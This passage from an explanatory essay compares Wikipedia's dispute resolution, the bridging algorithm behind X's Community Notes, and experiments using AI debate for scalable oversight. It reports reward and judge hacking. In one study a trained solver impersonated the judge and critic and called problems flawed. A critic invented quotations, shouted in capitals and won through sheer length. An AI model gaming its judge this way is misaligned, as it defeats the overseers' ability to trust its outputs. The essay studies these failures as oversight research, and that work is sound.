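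This does not prove that the lack of opposing editors caused the problem, because Grokipedia also has a different author, different rules on sources and an owner with strong political views. The researchers also did not check whether its claims were true, and they found at least one entry, on a Canadian actress, that was more readable than Wikipedia's. A fairer test would have the same AI system write each entry twice, once alone and once with an opponent that could challenge its sources, and ask specialists to compare the results.

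### How often capture happens

Grabowski and Klein studied Wikipedia's coverage of the Holocaust in Poland because they already suspected a problem, and Kharazian, Starbird and Hill chose the Croatian edition because it had failed. Cases chosen this way can't show how often one side takes control. If Wikipedia had 1,000 fiercely disputed topics, researchers looking for such cases could write up three of them whether the true number was 3 or 300.

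Known cases could make capture seem either more or less common than it is. Disputes that end in a good article rarely attract historians or journalists. But a group that drives away every critic may leave nobody to report it, and the Polish case came to light partly because a few opponents refused to leave. The Polish dispute was also extreme. El_C, who had dealt with many others as an administrator, wrote of the conflicts over Israel and Palestine, India and Pakistan, and American politics that "none of them comes close".

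## Community Notes and the rule that opposed sides must agree

A large enough group can win a dispute on Wikipedia without persuading anyone on the other side. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), has a rule meant to prevent this. Users write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other users rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Twitter began testing the system in 2021 as Birdwatch. Meta has since adopted X's published algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

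Suppose someone claims in a popular post that there have been 900 wars since the United Nations was created. Ruth writes a note with a lower figure and a link to a source. She doesn't have to agree on the wording with Omar, who can rate her note or write his own. Contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. These raters have no shared text to negotiate, so they are closer to the judge in an AI debate than Wikipedia's editors are.

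### How a note gets its score

The method is a form of bridging-based ranking, which favours content that appeals to people on both sides of a divide. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe a model that predicts every rating as a sum of four terms:

predicted rating = c + r + n + (p × q)

Here c is a constant for how readily people rate notes helpful in general, r is how lenient this rater is, and n is the note's own term. The last term multiplies the rater's position on an axis, p, by the note's position on it, q, so it raises the prediction when both are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

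The model places raters along an axis at the positions that best fit their past ratings, so people who tend to like the same notes end up close together. The model has no labels for who is on the left or the right, but *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that in practice the axis closely matches political ideology.

X shows a note if n is at least 0.40, q is less than 0.5 from the centre, and the note passes some further checks. Imagine two notes with 20 ratings each, 16 of them "helpful" and 4 "not helpful". To keep the sums simple, every rater has a c + r of 0.2 and sits at either −1 or 1:

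| | Approval at −1 | Approval at 1 | Overall | n before penalty | n after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Note B | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.41 |

For a rater halfway between the sides, p is zero, so the prediction is 0.2 + n. For Note A that prediction is 0.5, halfway between full approval and none, so its n is 0.30. Both sides give Note B 0.8, so its n is 0.60.

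The model then pulls n towards zero. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that this has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. Note B's score therefore becomes 0.60 × 20/29, or 0.41, and X shows it. With ten ratings in the same proportions, it would score 0.32 and stay hidden.

Under this rule, a note can pass without majority support on both sides. In this example, a note that everyone at −1 approves would eventually pass if slightly more than 20 per cent of the raters at 1 also approved it.

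### A test against a supermajority vote

Birdwatch originally recommended a note if at least 84 per cent of its ratings were "helpful". Wojcik and colleagues compared that supermajority rule with the new bridging rule in a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021. They randomly assigned people to see a potentially misleading tweet either alone or with a note. Notes chosen by the supermajority rule made people 22 per cent less likely to agree with the tweet, and notes chosen by the bridging rule made them 41 per cent less likely. Republicans also found the bridging notes more helpful than the supermajority notes, by about ten percentage points, as did Democrats, by about three.

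The 41 per cent is probably too high, because the researchers used this survey to choose among several algorithms, and the best result in such a comparison tends to be partly due to chance. In a second survey, in April 2022, the effect was 26 per cent. That survey used a lower cut-off than Twitter did for displaying notes, which may also have reduced the effect, and it didn't include the supermajority rule for comparison. Both surveys measured whether notes changed readers' minds, so a persuasive note with a mistake in it would have done well too.

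### Are the notes right?

A 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, cited in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), found that 97 per cent of the notes it examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. That is impressive, but the study covers only one subject, which has plenty of medical literature to cite. To learn what the agreement rule adds, we would also need to know how accurate the hidden notes are.

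*Fact-check?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how well each stage separates true posts from false ones. It covers 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok to check:

| Grok's verdict on the post | Someone wrote a note flagging it | X showed such a note, if one existed | Posts with a displayed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 25.4% | 27.5% | 7.0% |
| Accurate | 10.0% | 15.5% | 1.6% |

Inaccurate posts were 2.5 times as likely as accurate ones to attract a note, and notes on inaccurate posts were 1.8 times as likely to pass as notes on accurate ones. So the writers' choices of which posts to annotate did more to separate inaccurate posts from accurate ones than the raters and the agreement rule did. Some notes on accurate posts were probably fair, since 37 per cent of the displayed ones dealt with framing, context or side details without disputing the main claim. Grok's verdicts can also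 be wrong, which would make the difference between the two rows less clear.

### Notes that come late or never

A displayed note slows a post's spread. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, tracked 40,074 posts from the spring of 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note. X eventually showed a note on 16.9 per cent of them. The researchers compared each of these with a synthetic control, a weighted average of posts that never got a note but had spread in the same way until the note appeared. After that point, the posts with notes had 45.7 per cent fewer further reposts than the controls.

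But over the whole life of the post, the reduction was only 11.4 per cent. Together, the two figures imply that about three-quarters of the reposts had happened before the note arrived. The method also assumes that, without the notes, both groups of posts would have kept spreading alike. As a check, the researchers treated each note as if it had appeared an hour earlier and found no effect in that hour, as expected if the assumption holds.

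Delay is still a problem. Laprevotte reports that X publishes 9 per cent of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and that Meta publishes 6 per cent. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the ratings company NewsGuard examined false election claims and found that X had failed to flag 93.1 per cent of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

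Many notes stay hidden because too few people rate them, rather than because raters disagree. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 hidden notes that failed only the 0.40 threshold. A third of them were like Note B with ten ratings, in that their ratings were good enough but too few. Among the older notes in this group, 44 per cent received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day. A developer running an AI debate would avoid this problem by assigning a judge.

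Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger, on several measures, than those of notes X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule added 35,945 publications, and a separate sample of raters thought them about as good as the notes that only X's rule had published. But notes that passed under both rules appeared a median of 0.9 hours sooner under the proposed rule. Most of the delay probably comes earlier, while people are still writing and rating the note.

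### Agreement that doesn't last

X keeps recalculating a note's score after displaying it. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 437,396 notes from November 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed 10 per cent of them, and 30.2 per cent of those later disappeared. Notes on posts about health or politics were more likely to disappear.

Notes drew a surge of new ratings once they were displayed, and this larger group of raters was more divided than the first raters, who had agreed. Contributors whose past ratings resembled the note writer's became more supportive, while those with opposite records became more negative. Chuai and colleagues estimate that the opponents' negative ratings played a substantial part in the disappearances. The study didn't check the notes' accuracy, so some may have deserved to disappear.

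Some of the hostility is organised. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note refuting a post that claimed Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin B shots. The note reached helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the post then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers on the messaging app Telegram to vote the note down, and about a day later the note lost that status. The timing suggests the appeal contributed, though it may not have been the only cause. Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this Telegram channel and one other.

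On Wikipedia, this would count as canvassing, which is what editors banned Larry Sanger for. The agreement rule gives some protection against a crowd that wants to push a note through, because the crowd would need support from the other side, but much less against a crowd that wants to block one.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let people run AI systems that propose notes. X labels these notes as AI-written, and human contributors still decide which ones appear. The biggest such system belongs to the Community Notes team. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it wrote 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of displayed ones, though its notes received only 22 per cent of contributors' ratings. No human had proposed a note on 42 per cent of the posts with a displayed note.

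The system is good at predicting what raters will accept. One of its language models had extra training on what people had found helpful. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to pass, and another can delete a note after as few as three ratings if the note seems likely to fail. Some checks concern evidence, such as whether a linked source contains the image in the post, but the main measure of success is the raters' approval.

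That is very close to training a debater on a judge's verdicts, and it carries the same risk of judge hacking. Miller and colleagues don't compare the accuracy of the AI system's notes and human notes, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the system's success comes from being right.

In an independent test from November 2025 to January 2026, Li and Bakker's own AI writer posted 1,614 notes. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

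Even so, X displayed 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human ones. The AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came after the human ones and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18 for the human notes.

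Raters were more likely to say that the AI notes had good sources and less likely to call them argumentative, but they complained more often that the notes weren't needed. The AI writer tended to take jokes literally and correct them.

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises after contributors suggest changes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that only 1.8 per cent of these notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 per cent of notes written by AI alone and 9.0 per cent of those written by people alone. Some contributors objected to AI on principle, but only in about 5 per cent of suggestions. A shortage of ratings probably mattered more, since the median collaborative note had five raters and the median human note had 23.

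The revisions did help. Suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim were associated with a rise of 0.085 in the note's score, which is large given that the threshold is 0.40. Formatting suggestions were associated with a rise of 0.081, so raters seem to have rewarded tidier notes almost as much as corrected ones. This seems to weaken the support that the first result gives to debate, where an opponent also challenges claims. The estimates come from only 285 revisions.

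### What a majority can do

Community Notes takes away much of the advantage that numbers give on Wikipedia:

| | Wikipedia's consensus | Majority vote of judges | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides | Policy-based arguments, as participants or a closer weigh them | Number of votes | Approval across a fitted axis |
| What a larger side can do | Outlast or exclude opponents | Win outright | Little without some support from opponents |
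| What happens without agreement | The earlier text usually stays | The larger side still wins | No note appears |

If most of one side stopped rating notes, the other side could not simply take over, as the remaining editors can on Wikipedia. At first, fewer notes would pass. But the rule can only bridge disagreements among the people who take part. Over time, the model would fit a new axis to the remaining raters, and two factions of the same party might then count as the opposed sides.

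A single axis also misses disputes that cut across party lines. Two people who disagree about politics may share a mistaken belief about nutrition. According to a document in the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), the algorithm in Meta's version also factors in whether raters are likely to disagree about similar topics.

A panel of judges in an AI debate could use the same rule to stop a debater from winning by appealing to one group's prejudices. As with the juries proposed for debate, this would help only if the judges don't all make the same mistakes.

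### When one side rejects a true note

The main objection to Community Notes is that whether people agree on a claim doesn't determine whether it is true. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) argues that the agreement rule can suppress fact-checks of politically sensitive claims even when the facts are clear. In the earlier example, if everyone at −1 approves a true note but only 10 per cent of the raters at 1 do, n can't rise above 0.35, so more ratings would never get the note displayed.

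Good evidence doesn't reliably get opposed sides to agree on a note. *Request a Note* (2025) found that ratings were more polarised for notes on political posts and for notes that linked to higher-quality websites, but less polarised for notes that linked to politically unbiased websites. A writer who wants a note to pass may therefore do better with a source that both sides tolerate than with the best one available.

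Wojcik and colleagues anticipated the objection. They accepted that the method needs some people from each side to agree, and that in an extreme case it might work only on trivial subjects. But they said Birdwatch was in practice producing high-quality notes on contentious political and health topics, and promised to keep monitoring this. They had also prioritized keeping bad notes hidden over showing every good one, because a bad note could damage the project's reputation.

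The reply shows that agreement on divisive subjects is possible, but not how often true notes fail to win it. The later evidence on disappearing notes and unflagged election claims suggests that the problem is serious. The preference for caution is easier to defend, because if a bad note would do more harm than a missing one, it makes sense to show no note when the sides disagree. A debate judge can similarly report low confidence instead of guessing.

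But a developer who receives a verdict of 50 per cent knows that the judge is unsure. When a post on X has no note, most readers can't tell whether the sides disagreed about a proposed note, too few people rated one, or nobody thought the post needed correcting.

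## Experiments with AI debaters where the right answer is known

Researchers who experiment with AI debaters choose questions whose answers they already know, so they can count how often the right side wins, which nobody can do on Wikipedia. These questions are narrower than the question of whether the United Nations has failed, and the arguments last minutes instead of years.

### Debates about a hidden story

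The first results were discouraging. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a long text, as Carro and colleagues recount. Results improved when only the debaters could read the text, usually a short story, and could show the judge certified quotations from it. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this method.

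In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that people judged more accurately after this kind of debate than after a consultancy. Many of the errors in consultancies arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). In 2024 researchers at the AI company Anthropic used AI models as both debaters and judges. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reports that the judges were right 76 per cent of the time when the debaters were especially persuasive, and 54 per cent of the time without a debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael improved judges' accuracy further by training the debaters to win.

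Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see everything the debaters see. Carro and colleagues note that in a 2024 study at Google DeepMind, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly when no text was hidden from the judge. Much of the earlier gain probably came from debaters supplying evidence the judge lacked.

An opponent did the same on Wikipedia by supplying the words that Tatzref had left out of a historian's sentence. But unlike the judges in these experiments, an administrator who could not read Polish had no guarantee that the quotations were accurate.

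### People judging unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text on 507 judges recruited online. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated each question. One defended a true statement and the other a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose a statement and rated their confidence both before and after the debate.

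About half the judges started with a false general belief about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The researchers could therefore see whether debate corrected mistaken people more often than it misled the others.

| What people saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, followed by a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |

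Only the first of these changes was statistically significant. The consultancies made people more confident without making them more accurate.

The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than the table suggests. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies, and with so few people, a final gap of nine points could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. Its final score was modest too, as a group of that size guessing at random would do at least as well about 9 per cent of the time.

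A second group read the same kind of debate, and 63.0 per cent of them were right before they discussed it with other people. Across both groups the figure was 61.3 per cent, which would be unlikely by chance. Debate probably helps people judge such questions, but they still get more than a third wrong.

Carro's judges seem to have changed their minds more readily than the Wikipedia editors whom Greenstein, Gu and Zhu followed, perhaps because the judges had no text of their own to defend. The consultancy result supports the concern about captured articles, such as those on the Croatian Wikipedia, because an unopposed account can make readers more confident in something false.

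Judges' confidence after a debate was a useful guide to their accuracy. They were right in 75.0 per cent of the verdicts they gave with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But a developer who kept only those verdicts would discard nearly three-quarters of the total. To avoid showing bad notes, Community Notes also hides most of what its users write.

### AI judges that check and AI judges that summarise

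A developer who wants to train a system on millions of answers can't ask people to judge them all, so the judge will often be a weaker AI model. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to several:

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, by far the smallest of these models, were statistically significant. Most of the judges had probably been trained on the relevant facts, so debate could add little.

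The researchers also told some AI judges to take a false view of the subject. Given a false view, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13 per cent of the time before a debate and 8 per cent after it. Consultancy raised its accuracy from 11 to 21 per cent. When the researchers gave it a true view, debate helped slightly and consultancy lowered its accuracy from 92 to 75 per cent. Debate seems to have reinforced whatever view the judge started with. But the researchers also told the judge to change its view if it found strong reasons to, and it may just have struggled to follow both instructions.

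In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined how AI judges that benefit from debate differ from those that don't. In their debates, a strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic (a copy of the same model) says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy they used for comparison, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. No model has to defend an answer it did not choose, so this is a tougher comparison for debate than a consultancy with assigned answers.

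They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge handles right solutions and how well it handles wrong ones. If half the solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is correct 50 per cent of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 33 per cent.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate (points) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
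|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns cover correct verdicts only. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge worked through the problem for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic, summarising the critic's objection as if it were testimony.

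Where debate helped, it mostly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions. That rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected right solutions about as often as before. This matters in training because a system rewarded for a wrong answer learns to repeat it. On the programming tasks, a second consultant did not help as much as a critic, so the gain did not come simply from using more computing power.

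The size of the gain is less certain. With simpler instructions for the judge, the first pair's improvement fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Five pairs are also too few to separate the two conditions from each other or from general ability, since the pairs that benefited were the most capable. In a later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems and described the condition as a threshold of ability the judge must reach.

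This result is relevant to the coloured flags that software puts on suspicious Wikipedia edits. Those flags may have prompted editors to look more closely, or simply to trust the software. Elasky and colleagues read their judges' reasoning and found that a warning from someone else can make a weaker judge check less, while a capable judge still checks as carefully as before.

They also tried leaving out the rebuttals, so that the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first response. In the three pairs that benefited, the verdict stayed the same in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. The AI debaters and their judge had the whole problem in front of them from the start, so a rebuttal had less to add than it does on Wikipedia, where editors can find a new source between replies. The result is therefore compatible with Shi and colleagues' finding that longer discussions helped account for the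 better articles of politically mixed teams.

### Panels that vote and panels that talk

Theorists have suggested using juries to protect against a single judge's mistakes. Carro and colleagues combined their human judges' verdicts and found that 62.5 per cent of majority votes were right after a debate. Giving confident judges more weight raised this to 65.3 per cent, the best result for any of their methods.

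Most of that success came from the debate rather than the vote. The same people, judging alone, were right 61.3 per cent of the time, so voting added about one percentage point and weighting by confidence added about three more. With only about 72 groups, either difference could be due to chance. If three judges of this ability made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 67 per cent of the time.

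Discussion did not help people find the right answer either. In the groups that discussed the debate for three to ten minutes, 63.0 per cent of people were right before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. This result doesn't support Wikipedia's preference for discussion over counting votes, but it doesn't refute it, because a few minutes of talk between strangers is a poor substitute for searching through the sources.

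Panels of AI judges behaved worse. The researchers gave some judges on each panel a true view of the subject and the others a false one, then had them discuss the debate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25 per cent of the time, and judges in the majority 8 per cent. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54 per cent of minority judges accepted the majority's answer, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent.

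What matters more is whether judges give way because they are wrong. These figures are for panels that did not have to agree:

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up a correct view | Minority judges who gave up a wrong view |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges of mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges of mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

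In the uniform panels, minority judges who were right gave up their view more often than those who were wrong, even though they had reported more confidence beforehand. This is only weak evidence against the idea that lies are harder to defend, because the difference was not statistically significant after allowing for confidence on both sides. Some models may also have held on to the false view more firmly because of how they responded to their instructions.

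The pattern reversed in the mixed panels, where discussion raised the accuracy of panels with seven judges from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Carro and colleagues gave these judges different demographic descriptions as well as different underlying models, so either could explain the improvement. This fits the studies of Wikipedia in which disagreement did less harm among editors with varied interests.

Steinsson showed how a majority on Wikipedia can grow because its opponents leave. The judges on these panels could not leave, yet majorities still grew because judges conformed. AI debate's rule that both sides stay to the end would keep debaters from dropping out, but judges in a correct minority can still conform to the majority when the panel has to agree.

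### Cooperation instead of debate

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares debate, in which AI models try to win, with an approach in which they try to reach an agreement, as Wikipedia editors are expected to do. The researchers gave expert-level multiple-choice questions to pairs of models and kept 620 cases in which the two disagreed and one was right.

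In the debates, each model defended its original answer for five turns. In the cooperative version, called disagreement resolution, the models looked for the crux, the premise or step that made them disagree. After each exchange, either model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five turns. A weaker model then read the discussion and chose an answer.

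| Help the judge received | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who did not interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Debate did very badly here. A judge who flipped a coin between the two models' answers would have been right 50 per cent of the time. There was also a simple alternative to cooperation. A judge who always trusted whichever model in the pair was right more often would have been right in about 64.6 per cent of cases. The judge did not know which model was better, but a developer could find out by testing both on questions with known answers.

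The judge also contributed little after a cooperative discussion. The models agreed in at least 96 per cent of cases, and the judge accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. When both models settled on the wrong answer, the judge almost never rejected it. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. A reader who trusts a Wikipedia article because nobody disputes it runs the same risk.

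With one of the two pairs of models, the researchers also varied the strength of the judge. Cooperation beat debate by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges, but debate beat cooperation by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the stronger ones. Perhaps the stronger judges could learn something from the conflict that the weaker ones could not follow. One pair of models is weak evidence for this pattern, but the result broadly agrees with the threshold that Elasky and colleagues found.

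Jiang and colleagues assumed that both models would follow instructions and reason reliably. This resembles Wikipedia's rule that editors should assume good faith, and it may explain why cooperation can work well in both settings. Debate is meant for cases where the developer can't make that assumption. To get the judge to accept a false answer, a dishonest model could pretend to be convinced by weak evidence or persuade an honest partner to give in. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest model would be a danger under either method, but they did not test one.

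### Conviction and the last word

Wikipedia editors mostly argue for what they believe. Experimenters usually assign AI debaters a side, which could affect how persuasive the debaters are. To measure this effect, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models 300 moral dilemmas and other contentious questions. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently across rewordings, and treated each model's answer as its belief.

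Models persuaded the judge more often when they argued for their own answer. This weakly supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when another model compared the arguments in pairs, it rated the arguments models made against their own answers as clearer and more relevant. When the researchers described the judge's personality and let the models choose a side, the models tended to choose the side the judge would like.

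The experiment shows what persuades a judge, but not whether the truth is persuasive, because the questions had no right answers. It also suggests that AI debaters might abandon their own view to please a judge, so Wikipedia's good-faith editors may be a poor guide to how they behave.

When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage, because the first could not answer the final attack. Developers can remove this advantage by having both debaters write at the same time, but on Wikipedia, whoever is still willing to reply gets the last word.

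### Training an AI system against a judge

The debaters in most of these experiments did not learn from the verdicts. Training on verdicts risks judge hacking, in which a system learns to exploit its judge's mistakes. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that systems in training easily learned to exploit AI judges of mathematics that had not been specially prepared for the task. The answers that fooled these judges were ordinary wrong solutions, with no obvious tricks that a developer could search for.

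In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether giving a model an opponent would reduce reward hacking. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) One copy of a model, Alice, tried to solve a mathematics problem, and another copy, Bob, criticised the solution. A weaker model read both and gave eight separate verdicts on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six favoured Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers knew the true answers but, in this training, used them only to measure the results.

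They tracked the quality of the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts and FN the number it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts and TN the number it rejects. Suppose Alice gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. If the judge accepts 65 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, the MCC is 0.63. If Alice then becomes more convincing without becoming more accurate, the judge might accept 69 right answers and 28 wrong ones. It would then accept 97 per cent of her answers, up from 75 per cent, but the MCC would fall to 0.14.

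When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and her accuracy peaked and then declined. She learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and almost all her solutions contained them by 60 per cent of the way through training. She also claimed that problems were flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob in the game, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up after its peak.

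| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The gain at the peak is only two percentage points. The steadier accuracy afterwards matters more, because a developer without the true answers would not know when to stop training. But the comparison may overstate debate's advantage. The researchers made each update to the model four times smaller to keep the two-player training stable, and only about half of the training examples were Alice's. She may have learned to fool the judge more slowly partly because she was learning everything more slowly.

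An imitation of training by Arcadia Alignment, a research group, also suggests that a critic limits judge hacking. For each of 28 questions, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of every solution, and a weaker model scored them. The group then calculated what would happen if someone drew n solutions at random and kept the one the judge liked best. If r is a solution's rank among N, with the judge's favourite ranked N, the chance of keeping it is:

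(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With ten draws from 50 solutions, the judge's favourite is selected 18 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a single draw. On programming problems, favouring the judge's choices in this way made solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging criticisms instead of typical ones made no measurable difference.

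Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that having a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than having none. Ten draws put much less pressure on a judge than a full course of training does, so an ordinary critic may be enough at first but fail later.

Rebuttals also had different effects across the studies. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, letting Alice reply to the critic helped on programming and logic problems but hurt on formal mathematical proofs. Kenton and colleagues saw no benefit with their normal judge. When they weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, a rebuttal almost made up for the loss. A judge that cannot check a criticism itself may need to hear the reply.

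No study of Wikipedia can test any of this, because its editors argue before changing groups of people over years, rather than adapting to one fixed judge thousands of times. Editors do learn which arguments succeed. In the fringe disputes, for example, some on the losing side began to cite the new rules on sources.

### What the critics learned

Bob was useful but not honest. In one version of the experiment, Kenton and colleagues told him to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions. In another, they told him to present the strongest case against Alice. After training, he behaved the same way in both, because his reward depended only on the judge rejecting her answer. He pointed out steps she had skipped, but he also quibbled about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. He invented quotations and errors when arguing before the weakened judge.

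The team's summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes Bob demanding, in bold type and capital letters, that the judge reject Alice's solution because of some catastrophic flaw. On Wikipedia, emotional appeals hurt the case for covering inequality in the article on capitalism. Editors could tell colleagues to stick to the sources and could ignore or sanction those who didn't, but the AI judge could do none of these things.

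Bob's most effective tactic was writing at length. In early trials without a word limit, his criticisms grew much longer and he won on almost every question, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Quanta Magazine had reported the same weakness in AI judges in 2024. Alice's accuracy collapsed because even a correct solution earned her almost nothing. The researchers solved this by penalising Bob for exceeding a word limit. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked, although at 150 words he became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

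The 150-word limit may leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle mistake. Wikipedia's three-revert rule has a similar drawback, because it also restrains editors who are right.

Kenton and colleagues also rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether or not that meant supporting Alice, but he improved only slowly. When they rewarded him for classifying her solutions himself, he learned to do it reasonably well, so he could recognise the truth but struggled to get the judge to accept it. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too reluctant to change its mind. Either explanation is a problem for debate, which depends on a judge that an honest debater can convince.

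Wells and colleagues got a less favourable result in another 2026 experiment with mathematics problems and a weaker AI judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse during training. Wells and colleagues had restricted how much their model could reason because it could already solve most of the problems. Kenton and colleagues limited Bob's words, but they also used harder problems and more capable models, so comparing the two studies does not show that the word limit alone explains the better result.

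A solver can improve even while its judge is being fooled. Suppose the critic's objections lead the judge to reject 80 per cent of right answers and 95 per cent of wrong ones. A right answer still earns a reward four times as often as a wrong one, so training still pushes the solver towards right answers. The DeepMind team plans to use only Alice's first answer after training and to discard everything Bob wrote. But anyone who relied on the judge's verdicts, as Wikipedia's readers rely on the outcome of its disputes, would wrongly reject most of the right answers.
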